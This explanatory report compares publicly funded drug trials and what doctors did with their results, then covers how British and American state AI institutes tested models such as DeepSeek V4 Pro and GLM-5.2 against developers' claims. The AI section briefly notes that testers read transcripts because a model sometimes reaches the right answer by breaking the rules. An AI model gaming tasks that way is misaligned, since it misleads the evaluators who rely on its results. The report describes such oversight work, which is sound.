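Genentech had warned that the trial was too small to reveal rare but serious side effects of Avastin. After the first results, Genentech and Novartis, its European partner for Lucentis, again raised concerns about Avastin's safety, according to Scrip's *Novartis, Genentech object to NIH study confirming Avastin equal to Lucentis*. Both companies had an obvious financial interest, but their concern had some basis. Over two years, 39.9% of Avastin patients had at least one serious medical problem, compared with 31.7%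 of Lucentis patients (adjusted risk ratio 1.30, interval 1.07 to 1.57).

Some evidence suggests that Avastin did not cause this excess. Deaths, heart attacks and strokes were about equally common with both drugs. Most of the extra problems were of kinds that doctors had not previously linked to such drugs, even in cancer patients who received 500 times the dose. *Bevacizumab and ranibizumab for neovascular age-related macular degeneration* reports that the other randomized trials did not find the same excess. The excess could plausibly be due to chance, but CATT was too small to tell.

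CATT supported what many doctors were already doing, since Avastin had become the most commonly used drug for the disease before anyone had tested it properly. But the trial contradicted Genentech's ranking of Lucentis as the better drug. A Genentech spokeswoman had told the Los Angeles Times beforehand that the company would still consider Lucentis the most appropriate treatment, whatever the result.

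### Was ALLHAT's diuretic the best of its class?

Chlorthalidone was the only diuretic ALLHAT had tested, but most American doctors who prescribed a thiazide-type diuretic used hydrochlorothiazide. Some researchers concluded that doctors were using the wrong diuretic, and in 2017 the main US guidelines named chlorthalidone the preferred one, according to *The Evolving Role of Chlorthalidone and Hydrochlorothiazide as First-Line Treatments*.

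In *Chlorthalidone, not hydrochlorothiazide, is the right diuretic for comparison*, Mehta, Pareek and Purkait (2018) urged a research team to replace hydrochlorothiazide with chlorthalidone in a planned trial against a calcium channel blocker. All three worked for Ipca Laboratories, an Indian drug company. If they were right, trials that compared newer drugs with hydrochlorothiazide had used a weak comparator.

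The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to veterans, tested the assumption in the Diuretic Comparison Project. The trial included more than 13,500 veterans aged 65 or over who were already taking hydrochlorothiazide. Investigators randomly assigned half to stay on that drug and half to switch to chlorthalidone (Crawford, 2023). The primary outcome combined heart attack, stroke, hospital treatment for heart failure, urgent treatment for blocked heart arteries, and death from any cause except cancer.

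Areef Ishani, who led the trial, presented the results in 2022. After a median of 2.4 years, about 10% of each group had had one of these events. The hazard ratio was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.16), where figures above 1 favor hydrochlorothiazide. Ishani told MDedge that the researchers had expected chlorthalidone to do better.

The interval rules out a reduction of more than about 6% with chlorthalidone in the patients and at the doses tested, although this superiority trial did not prove the drugs equal. Chlorthalidone also caused low potassium more often (6.0% of patients, compared with 4.4%), according to the American Academy of Family Physicians. In the chlorthalidone group, 15.4% of patients went back to hydrochlorothiazide, while 3.8% of the hydrochlorothiazide group switched to chlorthalidone.

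The design probably gave hydrochlorothiazide an advantage on side effects, because everyone who enrolled was already taking it and most people who could not tolerate it would have stopped before the trial began. Patients' switching back to hydrochlorothiazide could also have hidden a small benefit of chlorthalidone.

The dose is a more serious limitation. The American College of Cardiology's *Diuretic Comparison Project* (2022) notes that both groups took lower doses than those usually associated with fewer heart attacks and strokes. The trial mainly compared 12.5 mg of chlorthalidone with 25 mg of hydrochlorothiazide, which Ishani described as common doses in practice, according to Healio's *No difference in CV outcomes with two common diuretics among veterans* (2022). Doctors in ALLHAT could raise the chlorthalidone dose to 25 mg. The veterans' trial therefore doesn't show whether 25 mg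 of chlorthalidone is better than hydrochlorothiazide.

Patients with a previous heart attack or stroke had 27% fewer events on chlorthalidone (interval 6% to 43%), while patients without that history had 12% more (0% to 26%). The researchers thought this difference was probably due to chance. That seems reasonable, since nobody had predicted that the drug would help one group and possibly harm the other, but only a new trial in people with earlier heart attacks or strokes could confirm it.

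Later studies have not shown chlorthalidone to be better. *Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide and Kidney Outcomes in Patients With Hypertension*, a follow-up analysis of 12,265 of the veterans, found that chlorthalidone did not protect the kidneys better than hydrochlorothiazide. *Effectiveness of thiazide diuretics in patients with hypertension*, a meta-analysis of six studies, found no significant difference in heart attacks, strokes or heart failure, but low potassium and low sodium were more common with chlorthalidone.

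The evidence supports ALLHAT's advice about the drug class more than it supports the later preference for one drug in that class. That preference came mostly from researchers and guideline writers, not from a marketing campaign, so public comparisons can correct experts' views as well as companies' claims.

### A standard epilepsy drug keeps its place

Focal epilepsy causes seizures that begin in one half of the brain. Doctors long treated it with carbamazepine. In 2007, a British trial called SANAD I compared carbamazepine with several newer drugs, including lamotrigine. Patients on lamotrigine became seizure-free about as quickly as those on carbamazepine and were less likely to change treatment, mainly because they tolerated the drug better. Lamotrigine then became a standard first choice.

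Two more drugs, levetiracetam and zonisamide, were later approved for use on their own after trials found them non-inferior to carbamazepine. Those trials measured whether patients went six months without a seizure, which gives little evidence of how well the drugs treat a condition that can last for decades. *The SANAD II study* (Marson, Burnside and colleagues, 2021) reports that levetiracetam still became widely used.

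SANAD II compared both drugs with lamotrigine. Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme funded the trial, as it had CUtLASS. The trial enrolled 990 people with newly diagnosed focal epilepsy at 65 National Health Service clinics and followed them for at least two years. The primary outcome was the time until a patient had gone 12 months without a seizure. A new drug would count as non-inferior if the trial ruled out a hazard ratio of 1.329 or more in lamotrigine's favor, equivalent to a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of patients reaching that goal.

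| Result | Lamotrigine | Levetiracetam | Zonisamide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio for remission; above 1 favors lamotrigine (97.5% interval) | – | 1.18 (0.95–1.47) | 1.03 (0.83–1.28) |
| Non-inferior to lamotrigine? | – | Not shown | Yes |
| Extra treatment failures per 100 patients at two years (95% interval) | – | 16 (9–23) | 23 (15–30) |
| Psychiatric side effects | 13% | 30% | 23% |
| Average cost of care over two years | £4,042 | £5,104 | £5,400 |

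Levetiracetam failed the test because its interval extends past 1.329. The interval also includes 1, so this does not prove that levetiracetam is worse. Zonisamide passed, yet Marson and colleagues advised against either drug as a first-line treatment. Their main reason was a secondary outcome, treatment failure, defined as stopping the drug or having to add another because of seizures or side effects.

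Critics of ALLHAT objected to a similar step from a tied primary outcome to a recommendation based on secondary ones. The case for that step is stronger here because both drugs differed greatly from lamotrigine in treatment failure, mostly because of side effects. The main analysis also counted patients in their original groups even after they changed drugs, so someone who gave up zonisamide and then became free of seizures on another drug still counted as a success for zonisamide. In a second analysis that took treatment failures into account, lamotrigine was significantly better than both drugs.

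However, patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, and treatment failure depends on their judgment. A doctor who expects levetiracetam to cause irritability may notice it and stop the drug sooner. This could have widened the gap, though levetiracetam's popularity suggests many doctors already thought well of it. The trial is also weak evidence about children, since fewer than one in five patients were under 18.

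The higher costs came mostly from hospital visits and stays. Levetiracetam was by then available as a generic, so even a cheap drug can be poor value if patients tolerate it badly.

### Diabetes and the outdated question

Most people with type 2 diabetes start treatment with metformin. When it no longer controls their blood sugar, doctors add a second drug. The GRADE trial, sponsored by the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, compared four of these second drugs in 5,047 patients. One was glimepiride, an older pill that makes the pancreas release more insulin. The others were glargine, a long-acting insulin, and two newer drugs, liraglutide and sitagliptin, which act through gut hormones.

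The primary outcome was how long each drug kept a patient's long-term blood sugar at its target level. In *A conversation with David M. Nathan*, the trial's leader reports that glargine and liraglutide did modestly but significantly better than the other two over an average of five years. *Second-Line Pharmaceutical Treatments for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that the trial found no significant difference in damage to large or small blood vessels, the main long-term danger of diabetes.

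Liraglutide was therefore among the best options for controlling blood sugar, though GRADE did not show that its better blood sugar control prevents more complications. Sitagliptin controlled blood sugar less well but had a safety advantage over glimepiride, the older pill. *Glycemia reduction in type 2 diabetes* reports that severe low blood sugar, which can cause confusion or fainting, was rare in every group but more common with glimepiride and glargine than with sitagliptin or liraglutide.

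By the time GRADE's results appeared in 2022, many doctors also wanted to know about SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys excrete sugar. The trial's designers had left the class out because it was not yet part of ordinary practice, according to *Emulating the GRADE trial using real world data*. They had also made blood sugar the primary outcome at a time when doctors chose diabetes drugs mainly by how well they lowered it. *Second-Line Pharmaceutical Treatments* later found that patients who added an SGLT2 inhibitor had better blood sugar control and less heart, kidney and liver disease than those on older pills. That study was not randomized, but it shows why doctors wanted the class included.

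By the time GRADE answered its original question, the choice facing doctors had changed. This can happen in any long trial, because investigators must choose the drugs years before they can publish. Adding a new drug partway through can help, but in CATIE the group given the added drug was too small for precise comparisons.

Health records offer a faster alternative because researchers don't have to wait years for new results. *Emulating the GRADE trial*, a records analysis finished before GRADE's results came out, found that liraglutide worked better than glimepiride and sitagliptin, as GRADE later did. Records can also mislead, as a recent trial of blood thinners showed.

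### A clear winner among blood thinners

Clots that form in the deep veins of the legs can travel to the lungs and kill. Doctors usually treat them with apixaban, which Bristol Myers Squibb and Pfizer sell as Eliquis, or rivaroxaban, which Johnson & Johnson sells as Xarelto, according to Pharmacy Times (2026). Because both drugs reduce clotting, they can cause dangerous bleeding.

*Anticoagulation Stewardship in the Era of Practice-Changing Evidence* explains that for more than a decade after approval, doctors had to choose between apixaban and rivaroxaban using indirect evidence. The main approval trials had compared each drug with older blood thinners. Apixaban caused much less bleeding than the older treatment, while rivaroxaban caused about the same amount. This suggested that apixaban was safer, but the two sets of trials had enrolled different patients.

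The COBRRA trial finally compared apixaban and rivaroxaban directly. Public research funds in Canada and Australia paid for most of it. *Bleeding Risk with Apixaban vs. Rivaroxaban in Acute Venous Thromboembolism* (Castellucci, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,760 patients randomly assigned to three months of either drug. The primary outcome, bleeding serious enough to need medical attention, affected 3.3% of patients on apixaban and 7.1% on rivaroxaban, a relative risk of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.65).

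Patients taking apixaban had about one fewer bleed for every 26 treated than those taking rivaroxaban. Major bleeding, the most dangerous kind, occurred in 0.4% of patients on apixaban and 2.4% on rivaroxaban. About 1% of each group had another clot, but the trial was too small to show that the drugs prevent clots equally well. The whole confidence interval for bleeding favored apixaban, so the main result does not depend on the choice of margin.

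Patients and doctors knew which drug they were using, but a committee that did not know reviewed every suspected bleed. Patients on rivaroxaban take a higher dose for the first three weeks, and most of the extra bleeding seems to have occurred then, so the dosing schedule may explain the difference more than the drug itself does. This matters little to a doctor prescribing today, because both groups followed the approved schedules. The Medical Letter, an independent drug bulletin, concludes that apixaban appears safer at those doses. The trial excluded people with active cancer and those weighing more than 120 kg, so its result may not apply to them.

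*Comparison of the Safety and Effectiveness of Apixaban Versus Rivaroxaban*, an analysis of health records, matched similar patients on each drug and, unlike the randomized trial, found largely comparable bleeding. Relying on records would have been faster than running a trial, but would probably have given the wrong answer. The randomized result deserves more trust because doctors who already suspected that apixaban was safer may have given it to patients who were more likely to bleed, and matching may not have fully corrected for that.

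COBRRA was also slow, taking about seven years to enroll its patients. Its question stayed relevant because the same two drugs were still the usual choices when it ended, whereas diabetes treatment changed while GRADE was running.

### When warnings reach too far

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American public study, shows a different risk, that people will apply a trial's result too widely. It compared hormone pills with a placebo rather than another treatment. In the 1990s, more than one in four American women took such hormones, partly in the hope of preventing heart disease and dementia, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). The study of more than 26,000 women instead linked two types of hormone pill to more strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. After the first results in 2002, prescriptions fell sharply among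 women of all ages, and the FDA put its most serious warning on all estrogen drugs. But the women in the study were 63 on average, older than most women who seek help for hot flashes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*. In November 2025, the FDA began removing the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia, while keeping one about cancer of the womb lining for estrogen-only products. It has since approved new labels for a first group of six products. Later research found that the warnings had overstated some risks, but experts quoted in Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy* said the agency's announcement exaggerated the benefits. The decision casts more doubt on how regulators and doctors applied the results to younger women than on what the study measured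 in older women.

### Where a newer drug earned its place

The clearest successes for newer drugs were apixaban in COBRRA, where patients had fewer bleeds, and lamotrigine in SANAD I, where fewer patients abandoned treatment. Both outcomes matter directly to patients. Liraglutide's success in GRADE was narrower because it concerned blood sugar.

Plausible biological advantages predicted the results poorly. Genentech designed Lucentis as a smaller molecule that could penetrate the retina. It dried the retina better, but patients did not see noticeably better. Chlorthalidone stays in the body longer than hydrochlorothiazide, but it did not prevent more heart attacks or strokes in the veterans' trial. Five trials are too few to establish a rule, but they show why a public comparison should measure the outcome patients care about.

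The trials also filled gaps that companies had left for different reasons. Both diuretics were old, so no company had much to gain from showing which was better. The makers of levetiracetam and zonisamide already had their approvals. Bristol Myers Squibb and Pfizer would have benefited from a result like COBRRA's, but they would have risked paying for an expensive trial that showed their own drug was inferior, a risk that American Medical News (2012) describes.

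## Prescription records: what doctors did with the results

A public drug comparison improves treatment or saves money only if doctors act on it. ALLHAT recommended that doctors try a thiazide-type diuretic first. In several American studies, the share of newly treated patients who started on one rose by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, then stopped rising. CATIE found that a cheap older antipsychotic did about as well as three of the four newer ones, but it seems to have changed prescribing even less.

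### Reading a trial's effect in the records

Pharmacies and insurers record which drugs each patient receives. Researchers often look at patients who are just starting treatment. Doctors are reluctant to change a drug that is working, so a change in their preferences appears sooner in new patients' prescriptions.

Comparing a single figure from before a trial's publication with one from after can mislead. *Can multisite clinical trial results change clinical practice?* tracked US veterans' prescriptions for a long-acting risperidone injection that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had tested in a large trial. New prescriptions fell after the results came out, but they had already been falling for years. Meanwhile, use of a competing injection, paliperidone, had grown quickly from 2009.

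An interrupted time series deals with this problem by taking many measurements at regular intervals before and after an event. Researchers estimate the earlier trend, then test whether the later figures shift abruptly from it or start to rise or fall at a different rate. The result depends partly on which months they treat as the transition. *The Effects of Mandatory Prescribing of Thiazides for Newly Treated, Uncomplicated Hypertension* (Fretheim, Håvelsrud and colleagues, 2007) warns that researchers could manipulate the result by their choice of months, and recommends publishing the protocol.

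Even a good time series can't separate the effects of events that happen close together. ALLHAT's main results appeared in December 2002. In May 2003, new US guidelines, based partly on the trial, recommended thiazide-type diuretics for most patients. Companies were promoting rival drugs throughout, and some of those drugs became cheaper as their patents ran out. A comparison group helps only if the same events affected it equally.

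### A small rise after ALLHAT

*Antihypertensive prescriptions for newly treated patients* (2009) examined one large American managed care organization. In the year before ALLHAT's results, 30.6% of patients starting treatment received a thiazide-type diuretic. That share rose to 39.4% in the year from July 2003, then fell to 36.5% the following year. Doctors had the fewest medical reasons to choose another drug for patients without diabetes, kidney disease, heart failure or an earlier heart attack. In this group, the share rose from 33.1% to 43.4% and then slipped to 41.0%.

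The rise did not continue. Kent, Shimbo and colleagues (2014), in *Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010*, found that among older Americans starting treatment, 19.2% received a thiazide-type diuretic in 2007 and 17.9% in 2010. ACE inhibitors were the most common choice, at 31.3% in 2010. These figures can't be compared directly with the managed care figures, because the Medicare patients were 77 years old on average and about half had a condition, such as diabetes or heart disease, for which the guidelines might favor another drug.

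Curt Furberg, who had chaired ALLHAT's steering committee, thought the results should have more than doubled the use of diuretics. According to *Health Beat's* summary of New York Times figures, the share of all hypertension patients taking a diuretic rose from 30–35% before the results to about 40% a year later, then leveled off.

Doctors had responded more strongly to an earlier ALLHAT result. New US prescriptions for alpha-blockers rose steadily until 1999. The investigators then stopped the doxazosin group early because of excess heart failure, and by 2002 new prescriptions had fallen by 26%. Doctors probably change their prescribing more when they learn that a drug may be worse than when they learn that a cheaper one is as good. But marketing of alpha-blockers also stopped in those years, which may have sped up the decline.

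### Doctors teaching doctors

Furberg argued that researchers usually publish a trial and assume that doctors will read it and change their practice, which he said "doesn't work" (Landers, 2004, *Forces marshalled to spread word of hypertension study*). Drug companies instead send representatives to doctors' offices, and NHLBI, the agency behind ALLHAT, decided to do the same.

NHLBI's three-year education program cost $3.7 million, according to the institute's *Landmark Hypertension Treatment Study Launches Extensive Physician and Patient Education Program*. About 150 physicians trained to teach colleagues in their own communities about the trial and the new guidelines, in small sessions held at least once a month. They expected to reach nearly 30,000 doctors by September 2006.

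Some specialists objected to the campaign. Edward Frohlich of the Ochsner Medical Foundation asked whether the money for it should come from public health budgets instead of research funds. Michael Weber, one of ALLHAT's main critics, warned that it could draw NHLBI into a political and economic dispute and weaken the institute's standing as a source of good science.

*Impact of the ALLHAT/JNC7 Dissemination Project on Thiazide-Type Diuretic Use* (Stafford, Bartholomew and colleagues, 2010) measured the project's results. Its educators reached 18,524 physicians at a cost of about $200 each, counting the whole budget. Pharmacy records showed that thiazide prescribing rose 8.7% between 2004 and 2007 in counties where the educators had been active and 3.9% elsewhere.

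A survey of physicians suggests that only intensive teaching made a difference. In the counties with the most teaching, the share of hypertension visits at which doctors recorded a thiazide rose from 37.9% to 46.5%. It rose by 2 points in counties with moderate teaching and in those with none, and fell by 2 points in those with little. Nationally, thiazide use did not increase between 2004 and 2008.

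Counties were not assigned at random, so the educators may have been most active where doctors were already receptive. Several of the researchers, including Furberg, had also helped run ALLHAT, but they still described the effect as small, consistent with how little teaching each doctor received.

### A promise of savings in Houston

Doctors at a VA hospital in Houston documented their own response to ALLHAT in *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention* (Ashton, Khan and colleagues, 2007). In January 2003, weeks after the trial's results were published, a drug company representative gave the hospital's trainees a talk on amlodipine. A staff doctor then gave them one on ALLHAT and the value of thiazides. The general medicine section decided that trainees were getting mixed messages and banned representatives from its clinic area.

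Thiazide use in the section was already rising slowly, but the first clear shift came in August 2003, eight months after publication. That month, the section's chief told staff that a senior VA official in Washington intended to return any savings from greater thiazide use to the hospitals that produced them. A 90-day supply of hydrochlorothiazide cost the hospital $0.63, compared with $63.54 for amlodipine. The doctors discussed using the returned savings to hire another clinician, but the money never arrived.

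The section later ran its own campaign, with lectures, reminders in patients' charts and pocket cards comparing drug prices. Over a year, the share of its eligible patients on a thiazide rose from 32.3% to 41.4%, compared with a rise from 24.8% to 30.6% in the hospital's other general clinics. The section's gain was about 3 points larger, which may understate the campaign's effect because the other clinics had introduced their own lectures and reminders.

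The timing suggests that the promise of savings mattered, but doesn't prove it. The section first discussed putting ALLHAT into practice at the same meeting, so the doctors may have responded to that discussion as much as to the money.

### A mailing, a price display and a payment rule

Researchers in Canada and Norway tested three other ways of getting doctors to start patients on a diuretic.

| Intervention | Study | Started on a diuretic without it | Started on a diuretic with it |
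|---|---|---|---|
| Printed messages, Ontario | Randomized trial, 4,504 doctors | 27.6% | 26.8% to 28.3% |
| Display of patients' costs, Quebec | Randomized trial, 76 doctors | 19.8% | 26.6% |
| Thiazide-first payment rule, Norway | Interrupted time series, 61 practices | About 10% | About 25% |

The starting figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. The Ontario trial, for instance, counted only patients who began on a thiazide alone.

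*Printed educational messages fail to increase use of thiazides as first-line medication* (Zwarenstein, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2016) describes the Ontario trial. In July 2005, doctors received a respected medical newsletter with a two-page article on thiazides, a short card stapled to the front, both, or neither. Neither the article nor the card increased first-line use of thiazides, alone or together. Even in the least precise comparison, the confidence interval ran only from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.5, so the trial ruled out a large benefit. Ontario's public insurance covered the patients' drugs, which removed a financial barrier to prescribing thiazides but also meant that patients would save little by taking a cheaper pill.

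An earlier Canadian mailing may have had more effect. *First-Line First?* (Morgan, Bassett and colleagues, 2005) found that thiazide use among newly treated older people in British Columbia rose in late 1995 and 1996, just after an independent university group mailed two letters on the subject to every prescribing doctor. Use then leveled off at about 30%. The study had no comparison group, so Ontario's randomized result is stronger evidence of what a mailing can do.

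In Quebec, a prescribing program showed doctors what each patient would pay. *What is in your wallet?* (Tamblyn, Winslade and colleagues, 2018) reports that when a doctor chose a drug for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, a window showed the costs of the alternatives and recommended starting with a thiazide diuretic. Doctors could switch with a click, and those who declined were prompted for a reason. More new patients started on a diuretic, but among patients already in treatment, the overall share who switched to one was almost the same as in the control group (15.5% compared with 15.3%). Patients' drug costs did not fall, possibly because doctors more often added other drugs to the diuretic later.

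From March 2004, Norway's public insurance covered drugs other than thiazides as the first treatment for uncomplicated high blood pressure only if the doctor noted a medical reason in the patient's record. Officials did little checking and imposed no penalties. Fretheim and colleagues found that thiazide use was flat before the announcement, climbed during the three months before the rule took effect, and then stayed at the new level. The rule also set off a public debate about thiazides, which may have contributed to the increase.

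The two successful interventions reached doctors as they chose a drug, and both included a request to justify choosing anything other than a diuretic. Neither study tested that request separately, so its effect is unclear. Personal teaching can also work: an earlier randomized trial in Norway combined visits to doctors, feedback on their prescribing and computer reminders, and raised thiazide use by 10 points. But that approach was expensive, while the payment rule cost little to run and had a larger effect.

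Payment rules can also do harm. Maine's Medicaid program, which insures people with low incomes, required authorization before doctors could prescribe certain newer drugs for schizophrenia. Patients under the policy were 29% more likely to stop or interrupt their medication, and the state saved little, according to Newswise's *Restrictive Drug Policies Often Cause Schizophrenic Patients to Discontinue Medication* (2008). Norway's rule was easier to bypass, and a missed blood pressure pill is usually less dangerous than a gap in antipsychotic treatment. After Norway's rule took effect, 58.4% of patients reached their blood pressure goal within four months, compared with 56.6% before, and slightly fewer needed a second drug, but neither change was statistically significant.

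### After CATIE

Koranek, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of the CATIE trial on antipsychotic prescribing patterns*, reviewed the records of 1,807 adults with schizophrenia at a state psychiatric facility and found no significant change after the trial in the quarterly shares of first- and second-generation drugs. One facility can't represent a whole country, but market data also showed that the trial had very little effect on which drugs new patients received. Among patients who were changing or adding drugs, the share receiving olanzapine, the most effective drug in CATIE, did stop falling.

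Using national hospital data, *Trends in Antipsychotic Drug Use in the United States, 2000–2016* found a notable fall in the use of newer antipsychotics among adult inpatients between 2005 and 2008, right after CATIE's first results. The timing alone does not show that CATIE caused the fall. The researchers suggest an FDA action as a possible cause, and the data cover inpatients with any diagnosis, not just schizophrenia. Hospitals also did not return to the older drugs, whose use declined over the whole period.

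### Why prescribing changed so little

Furberg blamed the drug industry, whose sales forces promoted the newer drugs while hardly anyone promoted diuretics. The talk on amlodipine in Houston shows how a company could compete with the trial's message within weeks. Morgan and colleagues note that makers of thiazides gave doctors in British Columbia no free samples. Fretheim and colleagues also considered marketing a likely reason why three-quarters of new Norwegian patients still started on drugs other than thiazides. But none of these studies measured how much marketing doctors received, so we don't know how much it affected prescribing.

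Weber thought that ALLHAT's investigators had overstated their case. In his view, the trial showed only that the drugs seemed similar, and diuretics might not even be cheaper in the long run, because full doses require frequent blood tests and office visits. The point about cost matters more, because if the drugs are similar, the cheaper one is still the better choice. The Norwegian study doesn't settle whether diuretics are cheaper overall, because its savings estimate counted only drug spending.

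John Flack objected that the search for a single best drug was outdated. His objection applies better to later treatment, when many patients take several drugs, than to the first prescription. About three-quarters of the Medicare patients in Kent and colleagues' study started on only one class of drug, so doctors still had to decide which class to try first.

Cheaper generic versions of the newer drugs also weakened the case for diuretics. KFF Health News lists them among the reasons for ALLHAT's limited impact, and Kent and colleagues point to falling prices for ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers. In Norway, price changes roughly halved the savings from the payment rule, which came to only about $720,000 nationwide in the first year. Falling prices help explain why diuretic use stalled later in the decade, but they are a less convincing explanation for the first year or two after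 ALLHAT, when amlodipine still cost the Houston hospital 100 times as much as a diuretic.

### Was caution reasonable?

Doctors probably had good medical reasons for some of the weak response. ALLHAT found no difference in heart attacks or deaths, and critics had valid objections to some of its other comparisons. A doctor whose patient was doing well on an ACE inhibitor had little medical reason to switch. Later trials found no large differences between the main classes, and in 2014 an American guideline panel accepted four of them, including thiazides and ACE inhibitors, as first choices for most patients who were not black. For black patients, it recommended a thiazide or a calcium channel blocker. Doctors' choices for black patients partly matched the evidence, since black Medicare patients were 48% more likely than white ones to start on a thiazide after adjustment for age, illness and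 other differences.

Doctors had other, weaker reasons for not prescribing diuretics. Quebec doctors who seldom prescribed them tended to believe they worked less well, and relied more on their own experience than on research. ALLHAT had provided good evidence against that belief. Fretheim and colleagues thought medical reasons were highly unlikely to explain why so many Norwegian patients still started on other drugs. Doctors also had little personal incentive to save an insurer money, which may be why the promise of savings got attention in Houston.

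For antipsychotics, the case for caution is stronger. Perphenazine had not proved better than the newer drugs, its long-term risk of involuntary movements remained uncertain, and changing a stable patient's medication can cause a relapse. *Where Does Evidence from New Trials for Schizophrenia Fit* compared the evidence available before and after CATIE and CUtLASS on how many patients left studies early. The new data made the estimates more precise, especially for perphenazine, but did not change the overall results much. Doctors who knew the earlier trials therefore had little new reason to change their prescribing in 2005, although on this measure those trials had already given them little reason to prefer most of the newer drugs.

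## What state AI institutes have found beside developers' own reports

AI developers usually publish their own safety results for a new model in a system card. When a developer and a state institute have both reported on a similar question, the institute has typically confirmed part of the developer's claim and disputed or qualified the rest. Such comparisons are still rare because some developers publish nothing on the questions the institutes ask, and tests that sound alike often measure different things.

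### Two institutes and their names

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is a publicly funded part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. AISI tests whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons, how well the models' safeguards hold up, and whether models act against their users' intentions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models.

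The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency, and had an initial budget of $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce announced in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tests described below were all published before that order,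 the 2024 tests under its original name and the later ones as CAISI.

The American center, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a broader job than the British one. Its listed tasks include voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It must also compare American AI with that of "adversaries", oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies, and help ensure US dominance of international standards.

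### From access to report

In a pre-deployment test, a company voluntarily gives an institute access to a model before releasing it. In late 2024, the institutes jointly published the results of two such tests, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

To find out how dangerous a model can be, testers switch off the filters that normally block harmful requests. They run the model as an agent, able to use software tools and take many steps without a person guiding each one. The agent works in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from other systems. Testers limit the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that the model can read and write during a task. Afterward they score the results and read transcripts of the model's actions, because a model sometimes gets the right answer by breaking the rules.

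These settings can decide the result, much as the dose can in a drug trial. AISI has shown that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears. Filters matter even more, because a test without them measures the model's abilities, while a test with them measures what a member of the public could get from the finished product. An institute can't use a result from one kind of test to check a developer's claim about the other.

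Institutes can test an open-weight model without the company's cooperation, because anyone can download and run it. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the institutes' most detailed comparisons of their own results with a developer's claims cover two of them.

### DeepSeek's choice of tests

In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's own results, it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

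The table shows CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 72% | 74% |
| Three contest sets | Mathematics | 92% to 95% | 96% to 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 60% | 44% |
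| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% |

The two models are close on the first four rows but far apart on the last three benchmarks, none of which DeepSeek's report included. CAISI also repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA-Diamond and got the same result, so the dispute is mainly over which tests to count.

CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model's chance of solving a task rises with its ability relative to the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two match. On CAISI's ability scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro 800, each plus or minus about 28, so Opus had about three times the odds of solving a given task.

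That figure depends on how the subjects are weighted. CAISI counted science, mathematics, software, hacking and abstract reasoning equally, so the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst make up about half of the total weight. Someone who mainly wants help with mathematics could reasonably weight the subjects differently and find no gap.

Still, CAISI's choice of tests is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, as investigators in a good drug trial do with their primary outcome. PortBench and most of ARC-AGI-2's questions are also secret, so models are unlikely to have been trained on them. CAISI therefore contradicted DeepSeek's ranking without finding an error in DeepSeek's numbers. But both measured ability rather than safety.

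### GLM-5.2 and its untested safeguards

Another Chinese company, Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and that its coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token usage.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared these claims with its own results. It agreed that the model was probably the best open one for coding, if coding includes hacking. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The standard error (a measure of random variation) was about 4 points for each model, so the gap is much too large to be luck. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on that benchmark than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai's claim was about standard benchmarks and equal token use, so a result on one secret benchmark doesn't strictly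 refute it, but it does show that the claim doesn't hold for coding in general.

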